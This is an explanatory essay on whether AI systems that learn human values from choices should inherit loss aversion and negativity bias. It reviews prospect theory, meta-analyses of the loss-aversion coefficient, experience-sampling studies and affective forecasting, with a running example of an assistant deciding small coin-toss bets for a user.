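# Should AI systems that learn human values inherit the human asymmetry between bad and good?

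## What it means to say that bad outweighs good, and how machines learn values

People often give a bad outcome more weight than a good outcome of the same size. Many will turn down a bet at even odds unless the prize is well above the stake, and one rude remark can spoil a day of pleasant ones. Psychologists and economists have studied this asymmetry for decades. It now also matters for value learning, in which developers build an AI system's goals by inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or writing. If people's choices give extra weight to bad outcomes, a system that learns from those choices may do the same.

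Suppose an AI assistant that handles small financial decisions for one user has seen her refuse a coin toss that would have won her $6 on tails and lost her $5 on heads. The toss pays 50 cents on average. A similar offer then arrives while she is busy, and the assistant has to decide for her. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage, already lets customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account, where the agents trade with whatever money the customer has put in. Marks and Vollberg (2026) point out in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that an agent which maximises expected returns will make bets that its users find unacceptable. But an agent that refuses whatever its user would refuse would give up about $100 in expected winnings over 200 such tosses.

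Which of these is worse depends on what lay behind her refusal, and "bad outweighs good" can mean at least four things.

### Four claims

- A loss counts for more than an equal gain when people choose. Economists call this loss aversion and measure it with a coefficient, λ (lambda): how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain in a person's or a model's choices. A λ of 1 means no asymmetry.
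- Bad events affect attention, memory, judgement and behaviour more than equally large good ones. Psychologists call this negativity bias.
- Bad experiences are more intense than good ones, or happen more often. This is a claim about affect, meaning how good or bad something feels, and about how much of each kind a life contains.
- Suffering counts for more than happiness, morally or for a person's welfare. The suffering weight, w, is how many times more a unit of suffering counts than a unit of happiness of equal felt intensity. A w of 1 means symmetry.

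### Losses in choice

The claim about choice has the most exact form. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people attach value to gains and losses and not to their final wealth. What counts as a gain or a loss depends on the reference point, the state from which a person measures the outcome. Often that is what she has now, but it can also be what she expected to have. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later gave the idea a formula. For an outcome x, in dollars above or below the reference point, its value is

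v(x) = x^α if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is below zero.

The exponents α and β bend the curve. When they are below 1, each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before, so winning $10 is worth less than twice as much as winning $5. The coefficient λ makes the loss side steeper. Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 graduate students and found a median exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses and a median λ of 2.25, though later estimates differ.

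With those numbers, and leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities, the formula gives winning $6 in the coin toss a value of about 4.8 and losing $5 a value of about −9.3. The average is about −2.2, which is below the zero value of not betting, so she refuses. She would also refuse with a much smaller λ, because any λ above about 1.17 makes the average negative if the exponents stay the same. So even if the formula describes her perfectly, this one refusal shows only that her λ is above about 1.17.

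The asymmetry between losses and gains depends on the reference point, the level from which people count an outcome as a loss or a gain. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students to compare an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum, and to find the sum that made the two bets equally attractive. The median answer was $112. It therefore took an extra $62 of possible gain to offset an extra $30 of possible loss, a ratio of roughly two to one. In a companion problem, the researchers added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything. It then took only $29 more in the better outcome to offset a $30 drop in the worse one. The gaps between the fixed amounts were the same, but the asymmetry disappeared when every outcome was a gain. A system that learns values from people's choices will therefore misread those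 choices if it assumes the wrong reference point.

### Bad events and their impact

Negativity bias is a wider and looser idea. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) divides it into four elements. Negative potency means that a bad event has a stronger effect than a good event of the same objective size. For example, losing $100 is worse than winning $100 is good. Steeper negative gradients mean that, as one approaches, a bad thing becomes more repellent faster than a good thing becomes more attractive. In a 1948 experiment, rats in an alley pulled away from a place where they had received shocks and towards a place where they had found food, and the strength of the pull changed more steeply with distance for the shock.

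Negativity dominance means that a combination of good and bad events is more negative than the sum of its parts. Suppose that someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. She shows negativity dominance if both happen and she feels worse off. Negative differentiation means that people make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. The usual evidence is that languages have a richer vocabulary for negative qualities. Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four and admit that the evidence for gradients is minimal. They also classify loss aversion as an example of potency. This is one of the places where the claims start to get mixed together, because it treats a pattern in choices as an example of psychological impact in general.

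Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, went further and argued for a general principle that covers close relationships, learning, emotion, first impressions and much else. By "stronger" they meant that bad things have "larger, more consistent, more multifaceted, or more lasting effects" than good things. For example, living close together makes two people more likely to become friends, but it raises the chance that they become enemies even more. They started from about 100 replies to an e-mail request on a psychologists' mailing list, and they gave more weight to agreement across many areas than to the strength of the evidence in any one.

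They reported hardly any exceptions. In a later interview published by the British Psychological Society, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, Baumeister said that several researchers had since hoped to find one, but that none had turned up.

That record is less impressive than it sounds. The philosopher Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, listed more than a dozen different measures of "strength" in the 2001 review, from marital longevity to responses in the brain, and found that the review used opposite results to support the same conclusion. For example, it counts both slower and faster processing of bad information as signs that bad is stronger. Exceptions will be rare if either result counts as support. Rozin and Royzman were more guarded, acknowledging a book's worth of evidence for biases towards the positive. Many of the individual findings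 may well stand, but a reader has to check what the researchers measured in each case and whether the good and bad events were of equal size.

### How the claims come apart

People can show loss aversion without feeling losses more strongly. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, asked volunteers to rate how they felt, or expected to feel, about winning and losing sums between £0.20 and £12, and to choose between sure amounts and 50-50 gambles over the same sums. Of the ten formulas the researchers fitted to the ratings of the 56 people in the final analysis, the best used the same slope and exponent for gains and losses, so losing £10 moved people's ratings about as far as winning £10 did. But when the researchers used these feelings to predict the gambles, feelings about losses carried more weight than feelings about gains, so the loss aversion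 arose in the step from feeling to choosing. Two further studies, one of which had people evaluate a gain and a loss within the same trial, gave the same result. If the user in the example resembles these volunteers, an assistant would be wrong to treat her λ as a measure of how much losses hurt her.

Negativity bias can also appear without loss aversion. *The attention–aversion gap* draws on process-tracing studies, which follow how people take in information while they decide, and reports that people attend more to losses than to gains even when their choices show no loss aversion. The review *Losses as modulators of attention* (2013) likewise reports that losses affect arousal, performance and frontal cortex activity where loss aversion is absent. The user might dwell on the $5 for a long time and still take the toss.

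The intensity of bad experiences is separate from their frequency. Baumeister and colleagues allow that good can prevail over bad by outnumbering it, and Rozin and Royzman note that bad events are much rarer than good ones. A life can therefore be mostly good even if each bad event in it has more effect than each good one. Intensity also differs from impact. One bout of nausea can put someone off a food for years, while a far worse pain that soon ends may not change how they live. The psychologists Peeters and Czapinski, whom Corns quotes, say that if a bad stimulus has more impact merely because it is more intense, that is a trivial effect of intensity and not a negativity effect. Strong feelings need not determine choices either. A professional gambler may hate losing far more than she enjoys winning and still take every favourable bet.

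The suffering weight, w, is the least related to the others. It compares suffering and happiness of equal felt intensity, so finding that pains are generally stronger than pleasures would not settle its value. Someone whose λ is exactly 1 may still hold that relieving misery comes before adding to joy. Someone else may refuse every coin-toss bet, attribute this to nerves, and think that a unit of pain and a unit of pleasure count the same.

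Some people do argue from the negativity bias to conclusions about value. The blog Overcoming Bias concluded from the 2001 review that people should describe their deepest moral values more in terms of what is bad. Adam Shriver, a philosopher whose work Corns discusses, used the bias as key support for the view that pain and pleasure contribute unequally to well-being. Such arguments may succeed, but they need a further premise connecting impact with welfare, which the experiments on attention and memory do not supply by themselves. Shriver's premise is that negative affect has an intrinsic tie to motivation that positive affect lacks.

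### From choices to a reward function

The assistant has no direct access to any of this. It begins with observations, here a record of bets that the user took or refused. To learn from them it needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's values, with her errors and biases, produce the choices that the system observes. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual one, which is older than AI and has served to describe how people choose between means of transport. It assumes that a person perceives the reward of each option plus some random noise, and picks whichever looks higher. With a standard choice of noise, the probability that she picks option a over option b is

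P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Here r is the reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the wider the gap between their rewards, the more predictable the choice.

The system then searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. If the user has refused the $6-or-$5 toss eight times out of ten, the formula gives refusing a reward about 1.39 higher than accepting. Only differences in reward matter in this model, so the system can set the reward of refusing at zero, which puts the toss at about −1.39. The assistant then picks the option with the higher reward, so it refuses the toss on her behalf.

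In this procedure, the effect of the asymmetry depends on the choice model. The standard model accounts for the user's values and for random mistakes, but not for a consistent tendency to give losses extra weight, so that tendency ends up in the reward function as if it were something she values. Another choice model could treat some or all of it as error, and since a single refused bet fits several explanations, the data alone can't determine which model to use. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, defines the reward to be learned as the evaluation a person would give after processing all the relevant information, and treats the person's actual answers as measurements filtered by attention. If the user noticed the $5 but not the $6, her refusal is weaker evidence of what that evaluation would be.

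*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem as a cooperative game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the reward of both, and the robot does not know that function at the start. The best strategies include active teaching and active learning. An assistant built this way might ask the user about a few small tosses before deciding about a large one. It would still need a choice model to interpret her answers.

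### Preference training of language models

Large language models learn values through a longer process. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers, usually written by human experts. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, using the formula above with answers in place of bets. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its behaviour before this stage. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, but the quantity it minimises still contains the choice model.

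A human asymmetry could enter at any of these stages. Marks and Vollberg note that the training text is full of people's reports of how outcomes felt. Raters might rate an otherwise good answer poorly because of one offensive sentence, which would be negativity dominance. Such an asymmetry need not resemble λ, because raters judge paragraphs, not bets. Raters also disagree with one another. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons produces a single score that depends partly on how the developers sampled the comparisons, rather than a neutral human preference. If some raters penalize a flaw heavily and others barely penalize it, the model may learn a weight that matches none of theirs.

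### Copying, correcting, or counting it as welfare

Suppose the assistant's designers have established that the user gives losses twice the weight of gains. They could copy the asymmetry, so that the assistant refuses the toss, as she would have. They could correct it, treating the extra weight as a mistake and removing it, so that the assistant takes the toss for its average gain of 50 cents. Or they could count it as welfare, treating the extra weight as evidence of how bad losses are for her. The assistant would then refuse the toss to spare her a possible loss.

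Copying the user's asymmetry and counting it as welfare lead to the same refusal here, but they differ on choices outside her betting record. Suppose the assistant must choose between relieving a stranger's toothache and buying the stranger a concert ticket. A designer who only wanted to copy the user's bets has no grounds for applying her λ to that choice, while one who counted the asymmetry as welfare has some reason to apply the weight there too, and in doing so moves from λ to w.

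## Measuring whether losses weigh more than gains in choices

One refused bet only puts a lower limit on λ. To get an estimate, researchers offer a person several bets and look for the point where she stops accepting them. They have done this many times since 1992, and their average estimates range from about 1 to well over 2. Much of the disagreement comes from which bets they offered and to whom.

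### Estimating λ from a list of bets

The usual test keeps the prize fixed and varies the loss. A person accepts or refuses a series of coin tosses, each of which wins $6 on tails and loses between $2 and $7 on heads. Suppose she accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5. If every dollar won counts equally and every dollar lost counts λ times as much, accepting means that 6 is at least 4λ, so her λ is at most 1.5. Refusing means that 6 is at most 5λ, so her λ is at least 1.2. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, take the midpoint, 1.35. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, offered the same six bets in euros but recorded the lowest λ that fitted a person's answers, which here would be 1.2, so two laboratories could report different coefficients for identical choices.

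This method assumes that value rises in proportion to money. The assumption makes little difference for small sums. Using the exponent of 0.88 from 1992 instead lowers the midpoint from 1.35 to about 1.30. The assumption matters more if gains and losses have different exponents, because λ then depends on the unit of currency, as Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. With exponents of 0.9 for gains and 0.8 for losses, a λ of 1.3 in dollars becomes about 2.1 in cents, although the person's choices are the same.

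The method also assumes that she gives a 50% chance of losing the same weight as a 50% chance of winning. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, give an example in which this assumption is false. Someone gives the chance of winning a weight of 0.5 and the chance of losing a weight of 0.4, and doesn't care whether she plays a coin toss that would win or lose her the same sum. The simple method would give her a λ of 1, but her actual λ is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The method misses her greater dislike of the loss because the lower weight she gives to the chance of losing offsets it.

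Finally, the person has to treat not betting as her reference point and answer consistently. Someone who accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $3 has no single stopping point, and researchers usually drop her from the analysis.

Averaging across people can also make a group look loss averse when its members' biases are balanced. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, imagine one person who gives losses twice the weight of gains (a coefficient of 2) and another who gives gains twice the weight of losses (a coefficient of 0.5). Their biases are equal and opposite, but their average coefficient is 1.25, which looks like mild loss aversion. A median avoids this problem but can be crude when the list has only a few bets.

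### The averages in the literature

The best-known figure is still Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. The students in their study made choices with no money at stake, and Brown and colleagues note that the paper reported neither a mean nor any measure of spread. Researchers still treat the figure as a constant. For instance, *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2.25 as its human benchmark, allows a range of only 2.00 to 2.50, and gives the original sample size as 300 instead of 25.

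The largest attempt to replace it, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This interval shows the uncertainty about the average, not the range in which most people fall. In the 2021 version, about 94% of the estimates were above 1, but a long tail of high values pulled the mean above the median of 1.69.

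Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated λ at 1.31. They drew on a narrower set of studies than Brown and colleagues, who accepted any empirical paper that estimated λ, including studies of share prices, television game shows and transport, and used each paper's own estimate. Walasek and colleagues included only published experiments on bets that mixed gains with losses, and only where they could get the raw data. That left 17 articles, but they could fit the same formula to all of them. By Zeif and Yechiam's count, only six of the 19 data sets in those articles showed statistically significant loss aversion.

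A third meta-analysis, which Brown and colleagues describe, covers 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands. Its estimate of loss aversion is 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between the studies. The unpublished studies found less loss aversion than the published ones, which suggests that journals may favour high estimates.

The lowest estimate comes from the same data as the highest meta-analytic one. In *Loss aversion is not robust* (2025), Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' collection, using bets in which gains and losses were equal in size and did not come in a set order. Yechiam and Tarabeih report the result as a λ of 1.07, which is not significantly different from 1. If that is right, most of the apparent loss aversion in the larger collection depends on how researchers laid out the bets. But Brown and colleagues had found that few study characteristics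 were strongly related to the size of the estimates.

The choice of average affects how much the assistant should risk losing on the user's behalf. If it assumes that value is proportional to money, it should risk at most $6/λ for an even chance of winning $6.

| Source | Evidence | λ | Largest acceptable loss against a $6 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 25 graduate students | 2.25 | $2.67 |
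| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles | 1.955 | $3.07 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 17 articles, one formula for all | 1.31 | $4.58 |
| Yechiam and Zeif, 2025 | Brown data, equal-sized and unordered gains and losses | 1.07 | $5.61 |

With any of the first three values the assistant refuses the $6-or-$5 toss, and with 1.07 it accepts.

### Whether the test produces the result

The argument about design became heated in 2018, when David Gal and Derek Rucker published *The Loss of Loss Aversion*. They held that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do, and that which weighs more depends on the context. Much of what economists call loss aversion could instead be inertia, since people leave things as they are unless they have a reason to act. In most betting tests, refusing a bet leaves things as they are, so a refusal might come from either loss aversion or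 inertia. Collins (2019) goes through their case in detail in *The case against loss aversion*.

Gal and Rucker tried to separate the two by giving people either a pen or a chocolate bar. When offered a swap, people tended to keep what they had. When they instead had to choose between keeping their item and swapping it, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with. Collins notes that the second question may also have changed people's reference point, in which case loss aversion could still explain the difference. The evidence on bets is more direct. Gal and Rucker cite research in which people chose between $0 for certain and an even chance of winning or losing $10, so that neither option was the default. People showed little loss aversion unless the stakes were large.

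Mrkva and colleagues replied with data on 17,720 people. Their first sample was 360 car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, who went through the €6 list. The buyers' mean λ was 1.12, and about 52% refused the toss that could win €6 or lose €5. The other participants came from four surveys of American households, most of which asked about a hypothetical investment with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Only about 4% said they would risk $100 to win $100. The median λ was 2.0 in all four surveys, and the means were between 3.3 and 3.7.

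These samples included more than 3,000 millionaires, whose median λ was also 2. That is a good answer to one of Gal and Rucker's objections, that the sums in these experiments might be large for students and so produce ordinary caution about money. But the gap between 1.12 and 3.7 also needs explaining. Mrkva and colleagues suggested that the European study's smaller stakes and younger participants might account for part of it.

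Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the lists had influenced people's choices. Before changing the design, they repeated the original tasks with 400 people online and got much the same result. Only 22.8% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6.

One problem was that no possible loss on the $100 list was bigger than the gain. Someone who gives losses less weight than gains can show it only by accepting every bet, while someone who gives losses more weight can stop at several points. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that a person who stopped at random would have an average λ of 3.47, which is inside the range that Mrkva and colleagues reported for their surveys. The Americans in those surveys were not stopping at random, however. About 25% of them accepted the possible $50 loss and about 4% accepted the $100 loss, compared with the 40% and 20% that random stopping would have produced. These figures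 show that people were cautious, but the average λ is a poor guide to how cautious they were.

The order of the bets also mattered on the $6 list. The mean λ was 1.59 when the losses rose steadily from one bet to the next and 1.32 when the same bets came in random order. Zeif and Yechiam think some people treat a rising list like a multiple-choice exam and pick the bet with the smallest loss as the right answer. The order made no significant difference on the $100 list.

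Next they balanced the range, pairing the $6 prize with possible losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8, again in random order. The even toss was accepted by 50.7% of people, and the mean λ was 0.92. That mean is also flawed, because random stopping on the balanced list gives an average of about 0.88 if accepting every bet counts as a λ of 0, as in Zeif and Yechiam's own example. The share who accepted the even toss is better evidence, and it shows no lean toward either losses or gains.

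The wording had a smaller effect, in the direction Gal and Rucker would predict. The mean λ was 1.00 when people accepted or refused a toss and 0.84 when they chose between the toss and getting $0.

Some researchers instead estimate λ from prices, dividing what a person demands to give something up by what she would pay to get it. Mrkva and colleagues did this with a model car and with car features such as safety and comfort, and got averages between 1.8 and 2.7. They found that people who scored high on these measures also tended to score high on bets, with correlations of about 0.5, and took this as a sign of a common cause. Zeif and Yechiam found a correlation of only about 0.17 when they used a lottery ticket and put the bets in random order. Their participants asked 1.73 times as much to sell the ticket as they would pay to buy it, but their mean λ on the $6 tosses was 0.91. An assistant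 that learned λ from the prices its user sets for her old furniture could badly misjudge which bets she would take.

### Small and large stakes

Even with the lists balanced, the size of the bet affected people's choices. Zeif and Yechiam asked people whether they would accept coin tosses with equal gains and losses at several stakes. About 64% accepted at $10, 50% at $20, and roughly a third at both $40 and $100. The mean λ was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for losses averaging $100. Across five studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for losses averaging up to $20.

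In one of these studies, which used real money, 68.5% of participants accepted the even $6 toss, and the mean λ was only 0.64. But the researchers had given each participant $8 to gamble with, so those who lost were handing back money they had just received. Zeif and Yechiam acknowledge that this may not feel like losing one's own money.

Small stakes matter in this debate because ordinary risk aversion has trouble explaining why anyone refuses a small favourable bet. In the standard economic account, people are cautious because each extra dollar adds less to their well-being as they get richer. A few dollars barely change anyone's wealth, so this should hardly affect a $10 toss. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that using the account to explain such refusals leads to implausible predictions. Someone who follows it, and who would always turn down an even chance of winning $11 or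 losing $10, must also turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, however large. Loss aversion offered another explanation for refusing small bets. If people in fact accept them, loss aversion has less to explain, and the caution that appears at $100 might be partly ordinary risk aversion. But ordinary risk aversion also implies that richer people should be less cautious, and Zeif and Yechiam did not see that pattern.

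Bleichrodt and L'Haridon dispute the conclusion about small stakes. They argue that a choice to accept or refuse a gamble cannot separate loss aversion from the weight a person gives to the chance of losing. In their own small-stakes test, they first found the loss that made a student indifferent between nothing and an even chance of that loss or a €10 gain. They then found the sure gain she thought as good as an even chance of €10 or nothing, and the sure loss she thought as bad as an even chance of the first loss or nothing. The sure gain and the sure loss must then matter equally to her, whatever weights she gives to the probabilities. If the sure gain is €4 and the sure loss is €3, her λ is 4/3, or about 1.33.

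They did this with stakes of around €10 and with stakes 200 times as large, and could analyse the answers of 242 students. When the odds were known, the median λ was 1.24 for small stakes and 1.35 for large ones. Other definitions and a version with unknown odds gave somewhat higher values, up to 1.46. Differences between stakes were small and mostly insignificant for individuals, but the group medians showed less loss aversion at small stakes. All payoffs were hypothetical.

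Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's method addresses a weakness in the simpler tests, but it probably does not account for the whole disagreement. In their experiment, 76% of students turned down an even chance of winning or losing €10, while almost two-thirds of Zeif and Yechiam's online participants accepted nearly the same bet. These are raw choices, so adjusting for probability weights cannot reconcile them. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon asked many similar questions in a row, which may increase loss aversion. The two groups were also very different.

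### Students and everyone else

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, tested how much the results depend on who takes part. They ran three surveys with real payments on a total of 3,000 people, using samples representative of the US population. In one survey, people chose between $0 and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Although this bet loses a dollar on average, 60% of the representative sample took it, compared with 28% of a sample of undergraduates. Economists' predictions were close for the students, but they expected only 30% of the general public to accept.

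A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this. Only 39% of the same representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. Chapman and colleagues estimated each person's λ with a program that chose each new question based on earlier answers, and they included bets that lose money on average. The program started by assuming considerable loss aversion, yet about half of the public had a λ below 1, compared with between 16% and 32% of students. College-educated people under 35 in the representative sample resembled the students, which makes it less likely that the difference came from how each group was recruited.

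The results of this paper and of the meta-analysis that found a mean of 1.955, which share Colin Camerer as an author, can both be right, since laboratory experiments have relied heavily on students. Chapman and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Mrkva and colleagues, who also drew their household samples from the US population. About 5% of the people in one of those surveys would risk $20 to win $20, whereas 60% of Chapman's sample took a worse bet for smaller sums. Chapman and colleagues paid people according to their choices and offered the $0 as an explicit alternative, while the household surveys asked people to say yes or no to an imaginary investment. No experiment has varied all of these features together in the same population, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

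Other differences between people are less certain. Mrkva and colleagues found that older people were more loss averse and that people were less loss averse about things they knew well. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy, for example, were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about comfort. Zeif and Yechiam found a link between age and loss aversion in only one of their studies. Gupta and Mukherjee, in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion*, pooled seven studies and found a small overall effect of age, but it disappeared when they sorted people into age groups.

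### What a designer may assume

This evidence doesn't support building a λ of 2.25 into a system as a fact about human beings. For bets of about $10 or less, the most carefully designed studies give average values from about 0.6 to about 1.4. For stakes of $100 or more, they give about 1.35 to 1.65. Individuals vary far more than these averages do, and an American adult may be about as likely to have a λ below 1 as above it. A system could therefore sensibly start with a wide range of possible values, centred near 1 for small sums and nearer 1.5 for large ones, and narrow it using the user's own choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that language models tend to copy the λ in whatever paper they have just been given, so asking one for the human figure is not a reliable shortcut.

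The user refused the $6-or-$5 toss when it was a single offer that she could turn down by doing nothing. The assistant could learn more by asking her to choose between $0 and each of five tosses, presented in random order, with a $6 prize and a possible loss between $4 and $8. If it mostly answers accept-or-refuse offers as she would, it should also test her with that wording, since her λ may differ there. It should ask again before applying the λ it finds for a $6 toss to her savings.

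## Measuring whether bad experiences are stronger or more common than good ones

The user's λ describes her choices between bets, and a designer can't use it to work out how much bad feeling an ordinary life contains compared with good. That comparison depends on how often each kind of feeling occurs, how intense it is and how long it lasts. If good moments occur 2.5 times as often as bad ones and last equally long, the bad ones must be 2.5 times as intense on average for the totals to be equal. After-effects, such as what people learn from a bad event, are a separate matter.

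The answer also depends on when researchers ask. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain. People tend to judge a past episode by its worst moment and its end, and the longer trial ended less painfully. The forum post *supplementing memory with experience sampling* cites this result to recommend a method psychologists already had for avoiding the problem, interrupting people at intervals to ask how they feel at that moment.

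### How often people feel good and bad

Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet (2015), in *Emotions in Everyday Life*, used this method with 11,572 volunteers, nearly all of them French. A free phone app sent them questionnaires at random times of day, and they ticked which of nine positive emotions (such as joy, love and hope) and nine negative ones (such as anxiety, sadness and anger) they were feeling. Across 65,721 reports, people felt only positive emotions 41% of the time, only negative emotions 16% of the time, and both 33% of the time. In the remaining 10% of reports, they ticked nothing.

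The researchers report that people experienced positive emotions 2.5 times as often as negative ones. That figure matches the ratio of moments with only positive emotions (41%) to moments with only negative ones (16%), which leaves out the third of moments that were mixed. Comparing moments with at least one positive emotion (74%) to those with at least one negative emotion (49%) gives a ratio of only 1.5. Adding up the frequencies of the 18 individual emotions gives a positive-to-negative ratio of about 2.0. Positive emotions are more common by all three measures, but how much more intense bad moments would have to be to cancel out the good ones depends on which measure a designer uses.

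The result also depends on the list of emotions, which left out physical pain, boredom and tiredness, and counted alertness, reported 24% of the time, as positive. Volunteers could postpone or reject a questionnaire, and may well have done so when they felt terrible. Women made up three-quarters of the sample and reported a less favourable balance than men (a ratio of about 2.3 against 3.2, leaving out mixed moments), so a sample with equal numbers of men and women might have looked slightly happier. The questionnaire also recorded which emotions people felt but not how strongly, so slight unease before a meeting and an hour of dread both counted once as anxiety.

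Part of this lead may come from the positivity offset, a tendency to experience neutral situations as mildly pleasant. The neuroscientist John Cacioppo argued that it leads people to explore their surroundings when nothing threatens them. Average life satisfaction is somewhat above neutral in most countries, though not among people who are depressed, very poor or constantly in danger. Norris and colleagues (2011) found signs of both a positivity offset and a negativity bias, with the offset stronger when there was little to react to and the bias stronger when there was more. On that account, most of a person's hours could be pleasant even if her strongest reactions tend to be negative.

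A person in a waiting room can report feeling hope and still want the wait to end, so the psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked people which moments they would skip. The philosopher William MacAskill describes their unpublished survey of 8,500 people in a passage quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip*. At random times, participants recorded what they were doing and whether they would skip to the end if the activity would still get done. They would have skipped 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of participants, the bad outweighed the good. Participants were wealthier and better educated than average, so the results for people in general may be worse.

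These figures allow a rough estimate of relative intensity, assuming that the 40% is a share of time and that both numbers describe the same people. If a skipped minute were on average as bad as a kept minute was good, the bad would cancel 40/60 of the good, or about 67%. The reported figure is nearly 60%, so a skipped minute was on average slightly less than 0.9 times as bad as a kept minute was good. In that sample, bad moments were therefore less common than good ones and no stronger on average.

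Impatience could account for some of the 40%, in which case the true share of bad time would be smaller. People might skip a tolerable train journey because they are impatient for what comes next, so the moments they skip could be worse than average without being bad. But people don't always reason this way, because if they did, they would skip nearly everything except the few best days of their lives.

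People give less positive answers when asked about their lives as a whole. In a survey of Americans that MacAskill also cites, 40% said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16% said the reverse, and 44% said the two were about even. The 16% could be too low, because social pressure probably discourages people from admitting to a bad life and people may remember good experiences better than bad ones.

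### How strong the feelings are

The best evidence that bad and good experiences are equally strong comes from Charpentier and colleagues. Their volunteers' ratings of their feelings changed about as much for a £10 loss as for a £10 win. Before each round, volunteers learned how much they could win or lose. They then picked one of two shapes, knowing that one carried that amount and the other carried nothing. In some rounds they predicted how they would feel, and in others they rated how they felt after learning the result. The researchers compared each win with missing out on the same win, and each loss with avoiding the same loss. They found the same result using two other baselines.

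The same ratings show that people expected to feel more than they did. The formula that fitted best was

size of feeling = β × amount^ρ,

where β sets the overall strength of the reaction and ρ sets how quickly it levels off as the sums grow. For expected feelings, the average β was 0.857 and the average ρ was 0.512. For actual feelings they were 0.819 and 0.425. With those averages, the expected reaction to £1 is about 5% larger than the actual reaction, and the expected reaction to £10 is about 28% larger. The exaggeration applied to wins and losses alike.

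Psychologists call this exaggeration the impact bias. According to Wilson and Gilbert (2005), studies have repeatedly found that many kinds of people overestimate how intense their reactions will be and how long they will last, even when they know what the event will involve. Linda Levine and colleagues disputed the size of the bias. They argued that some of it comes from how people interpret the questions, because people predicting their feelings think about the event itself, while people asked later how they feel think about everything else as well.

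The exaggeration may be larger for losses. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues gave 51 students $5 each and told them a coin toss would either win them another $5 or lose them $3. The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. After the toss, the winners felt about as happy as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than they had predicted at both times.

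The researchers also asked 27 of the students what they expected to be thinking about ten minutes after the toss. Of those who lost, about 63% had expected to feel disappointed, but only 29% reported it. About 75% were thinking about the $2 they still had, though only 42% had expected to. These figures come from only 12 losers, who had $2 left to console them only because the experimenters had given them $5 at the start. Kermer and colleagues accept that this made the loss easy to rationalise, but reply that the students failed to predict how readily they would do so.

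Their other experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Of 54 people, about half played a card-guessing game that left them $4 up or $4 down, and the rest watched and predicted how they would have felt. The watchers expected losing to have more effect than winning. But among the players, winners were no happier than losers. That supports the claim that people exaggerate, but a game that barely changed anyone's mood can't show whether losses hurt more than wins please.

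There is other evidence that the pain of losing does not explain why people avoid losses. In a review, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) conclude that how happy people feel after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse their choices are. They also report that people with generalised anxiety disorder are more averse to risk but no more averse to losses.

The user may therefore have refused the $6-or-$5 toss because she expected losing to feel worse than it would have. If so, an assistant that refuses on her behalf would mostly be protecting her from a feeling she wasn't going to have. She might also have felt real dread in the few seconds before the coin landed, but she would avoid that if the assistant took the toss while she was busy.

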